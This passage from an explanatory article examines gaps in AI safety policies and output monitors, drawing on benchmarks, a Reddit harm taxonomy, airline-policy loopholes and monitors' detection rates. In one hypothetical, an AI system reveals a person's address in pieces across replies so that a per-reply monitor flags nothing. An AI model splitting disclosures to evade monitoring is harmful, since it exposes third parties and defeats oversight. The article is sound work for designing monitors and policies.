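| Monitors | Categories with no match |
|---|---|
| Azure, OpenAI, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard | None |
| AWS Bedrock | Self-harm |
| DuoGuard | Insults |
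| Google Model Armor, ShieldGemma | Self-harm, physical violence |
| Perspective | Self-harm, sexual content, other misconduct |

(The entry for AWS may be an oversight, because the team also reports a self-harm score for that monitor.)

A complete list doesn't guarantee detection. The team counted Llama Guard's "defamation" category as a match for insults, but Llama Guard 3 had an F-measure of only 1.3 out of 100 on insults in Singlish. Nor does a missing category mean that the monitor misses the harm. Google's Model Armor lacks two of the six categories, yet it came third of the 13 on the safe/unsafe verdict, with an average F-measure of 69.5 over the four languages. That put it ahead of five of the six monitors with complete lists. Threats of violence may well set off its "dangerous content" category, which the team matched only to misconduct. (A monitor that flagged every text would have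 scored about 87, because 77% of the texts are unsafe, so these scores mostly reflect how much each monitor catches.)

RabakBench's list is incomplete too. It has no separate category for privacy, intellectual property or specialised advice, so the team left the monitors' categories for those harms out of the comparison. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), who developed the seven-category monitor mentioned at the start, also left out part of their test data. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, they left 441 of 6,802 test prompts unscored because the original labels matched none of the monitor's categories. Of these, 24 concerned elections, which the developers had deliberately excluded from their policy. Leaving such prompts out is reasonable for comparing models, but it means that the scores can't reveal a missing rule,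 because the harms it should have covered are no longer in the test.

### Harms that people report

Finding missing rules requires starting from harms rather than from a list of categories. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts that described harms or serious worries about AI. It then built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from them, without seeing any existing one.

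The team compared the Reddit taxonomy with MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from the expert literature into 24 subdomains. The taxonomy fully covered 13 of them and partly covered 8. It didn't cover concentration of power, environmental harm or the welfare of AI systems, which few people would describe as things an AI product did to them.

Rowe and colleagues also name four harms they consider missing from MIT's list: unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, training on people's data without consent, the burden of adopting AI at work too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The first two are weak examples because MIT's list includes them, though in less detail. In their own comparison, Rowe and colleagues match their subcategory on gig work to MIT's subdomain on inequality and the quality of employment, and their subcategory on training data to MIT's subdomain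 on the devaluation of human effort.

Grief over a discontinued companion is the most convincing of the four, because the team matched it to none of the 24 subdomains. About 8,500 posts (1.5%) describe it. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently.

However, an output monitor couldn't have prevented this harm, because the grief comes from a company's decision to withdraw a model, not from any single reply. Nor could it have prevented the harms in many other posts in the dataset, which complain about bills, outages and banned accounts. Before adding a rule for a newly reported harm, a drafter should therefore check whether an output can cause it. For example, a reply telling a lonely user that nobody else will ever understand them could do harm, and a rule could forbid it.

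### Loopholes in the wording

A policy can also address a subject and still leave it unclear what is allowed. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests. Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. The audit found 17 points where the text supports more than one defensible action, which Cao calls loopholes. Fifteen of them were in the airline policy.

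Ten of the 17 are silences. In four of these, the policy has nothing on the situation at all, and in six a clause covers the topic but omits an edge case. Another four loopholes depend on something the policy never defines, such as when a 24-hour period begins. The last three come from rules that are clear individually but may or may not apply in sequence. None of the 17 is a direct contradiction between two clauses. Making the rules exclusive would therefore have done little for these policies, whose main problem was what they left out. (This is one person's classification of two customer-service policies, so the proportions could be quite different for safety rules.)

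One of the sequence problems is whether a customer with a basic economy ticket can upgrade to a better cabin and then change the flights. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on such a ticket, but it does allow the upgrade. A safety policy could have the same problem. If a rule forbids revealing someone's home address, an AI system might give the street in one reply and the house number in the next, and a monitor that reads each reply separately would find no violation.

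Three models attempted every task four times. They succeeded in 37% of attempts on the seven airline tasks with an active loophole and 51% on the other 43 tasks. GPT-5's success rate was 32 percentage points lower on the affected tasks, and the other two models' rates were each about 5 points lower. The overall difference is probably inflated because Cao looked for active loopholes among tasks with at least one failed attempt. With only seven affected tasks, one or two unusually hard ones could also account for much of the difference.

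The answer key is better evidence of the problem, because it permits the upgrade-then-change route in one task and forbids it in another. An agent that reads the policy consistently will therefore fail one of them. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, kept both answers and changed the user's instructions in each task to justify them, but left the policy as it was. Cao argues that adding one clarifying sentence to the policy would have settled both tasks and any future ones. When an ambiguous rule leads to a disputed label, monitor developers face the same choice between correcting the label and clarifying the rule.

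The two retail loopholes had no effect on scores, because the shop's software rejects the disputed actions however the agent reads the policy. The airline's software doesn't check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, so more depends on how the agent reads the policy. But the airline policy is also more complicated, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software checks.

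### Rules that exist but don't catch much

Detection can vary widely between categories, even when each has a written rule. For the benchmark *POLY-GUARD*, which is unrelated to the PolyGuard monitor in the table above, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies and tested 19 monitors on generated examples. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the monitors' average F-measure was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Their average precision on social media was about 0.70. If that figure held for both categories, the monitors would have caught about 73% of the hate speech and 17% of the identity misrepresentation.

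Kang and colleagues suggest that developers paid too little attention to some risks. But the benchmark applies Instagram's rules to monitors built for other policies, so a low score could come from a missing rule as easily as from a training gap. Improvement in one category doesn't guarantee improvement in another. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the misinformation score rose from 0.045 to 0.692, while the hate speech score peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

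Translated texts isolate gaps in a monitor's training better, because a translation should break the same rules as the original. WildGuard, a monitor that judges only whether a text is harmful, had an F-measure of 78.9 on RabakBench's Singlish texts and 2.3 on their Tamil translations. Some of this drop may come from poor translation, as human raters gave the Tamil versions an average of 2.5 out of 5. But Qwen3Guard scored 83.3 on the same Tamil texts, so most of the harm was evidently still recognisable.

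Developers can reduce a training gap without changing the policy, but doing so causes more false alarms. Self-harm was the rarest category in the data that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, with about 1,300 prompts. They gave positive examples of rare categories more weight in training, so each self-harm example counted roughly eight times as much as it otherwise would. When they trained a small test model without the extra weighting, its F-measure on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and false alarms on harmless prompts fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. The weighting applied to every category, so only some of the extra false alarms had to do with self-harm. The figures come from a single training run of a very small model, but the drop in detection is too large to be explained by sampling error in the test set.

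### Two public cases

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for new models would also cover emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide. The tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, but those categories didn't include a user who was unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT but not suicidal.

This was a gap in testing, but it is less clear whether the written rules also had a gap. The new test checks for content that is "disallowed" under OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence, so the company had a rule by October. According to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI was already working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. The Decoder reports that compliance on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97% with the October update. A starting point of 50% is what one would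 expect from either an old rule that nobody was testing or a new rule applied to a model trained without it.

The rule applies to replies that encourage dependence. It doesn't cover the grief that people described on Reddit, though the two are related. Posts about grief jumped again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, four months after announcing the new tests.

The case of AI-made undressing images looks more like a failure to apply existing rules. Rowe and colleagues found posts by people targeted after a widely used AI tool added a feature that could remove clothes from photos of real people. This kind of abuse was already familiar. The team matched deepfake abuse to three of MIT's subdomains, and in 2025 Kang and colleagues gave non-consensual sharing of intimate images as an example of a risk specific to social media.

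There may, however, have been a gap between companies' policies. A social network's rule against sharing such images doesn't necessarily stop another company's tool from making them, and each company could regard the problem as the other's. According to the European Commission, an EU ban on "nudification" apps under the AI Act began to apply in December 2026. The ban doesn't settle whether the tool's developer had a gap in its own policy. If that policy already prohibited sexual images of real people without their consent, the developer needed a block that worked rather than another rule.

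### The cost of closing a gap

A residual category, such as HaloGuard's catch-all, is bound to have a vague definition. RabakBench's version covers unethical, criminal or socially unacceptable conduct that doesn't fit any of its other five categories. The examples in its labelling instructions range from selling illegal pills to swearing about a long queue, though few operators would want to block the latter.

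Monitors also had trouble with this residual category. The best F-measure by any monitor in Singlish was 26.5 for its "socially unacceptable" level and 40.8 for its "illegal" level, compared with at least 63.8 for every other category and level. The residual category is the most common one in the dataset, so rarity can't explain the difference. Most of the monitors' own lists have nothing equivalent to "socially unacceptable", which explains part of it. But gpt-oss-safeguard worked directly from RabakBench's definitions and still scored only 14.3 and 35.5.

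A drafter can instead write a general harm rule that overlaps with the specific ones, such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm", but this can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful and 5 of those fit no specific rule. If the general rule catches 3 of the 5 and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it adds 3 catches and about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms. A residual category with the same error rates would produce about as many, since nearly all harmless replies break no named rule and so go on to the residual check.

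The general rule also gives the monitor a second chance to catch replies that a specific rule covers, as the overlapping detectors described earlier do. A strict residual category can't do this, because its training labels exclude any reply that belongs under a named rule.

The other drawback of a general rule is its vagueness. The judge models that He and colleagues tested rarely all agreed when applying the rule about humanity's benefit. Limiting the general rule to serious harm to people would make it easier to apply, though it would cover less. Operators can also use the rule only to send replies to human reviewers, so that its mistakes take up reviewers' time instead of blocking users.

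Reviewers can regularly examine cases that matched no specific rule and write new rules for the harms they find, but these harms are hard to find. If there are 5 uncovered harms per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing even one. The roughly 1,000 unmatched replies that the general rule flags would contain three. A general rule can therefore be worth having mainly as a source of cases for review, even if it is too inaccurate to block anything.

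User complaints are another source, and they are cheap to search. The whole Reddit analysis cost $3,515 in model fees. About 30% of the posts the filter selected did not describe AI harms. The team reports that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, but this figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts. The filter rejected about 90% of the full collection, so the sample underrepresents the relevant posts it missed. The reported figures imply that it missed one relevant post among the 50 rejected posts in the sample. At that rate, it would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts overall and found closer to 80% of all relevant posts, although an estimate based on one post is very rough.

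Complaints are also likely to under-represent people who weren't using the AI system. More than 70% of the Reddit posts describe harm to the person posting. With the address reply, the user got what they wanted, and the former colleague might never learn where the address came from.

Each rule added after a review causes more false alarms and creates more work. The existing training examples have no labels for the new rule, so someone has to recheck them to avoid the "assume negative" problem, where unlabeled examples are treated as if they don't break the rule.

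Drafters can look for gaps before any failures occur. Cao found all 17 loopholes by reading the policies, before examining any of the agents' attempts, and the attempts later confirmed only 5 of them. A review limited to failed cases would have missed the other 12, though some of those may never matter.
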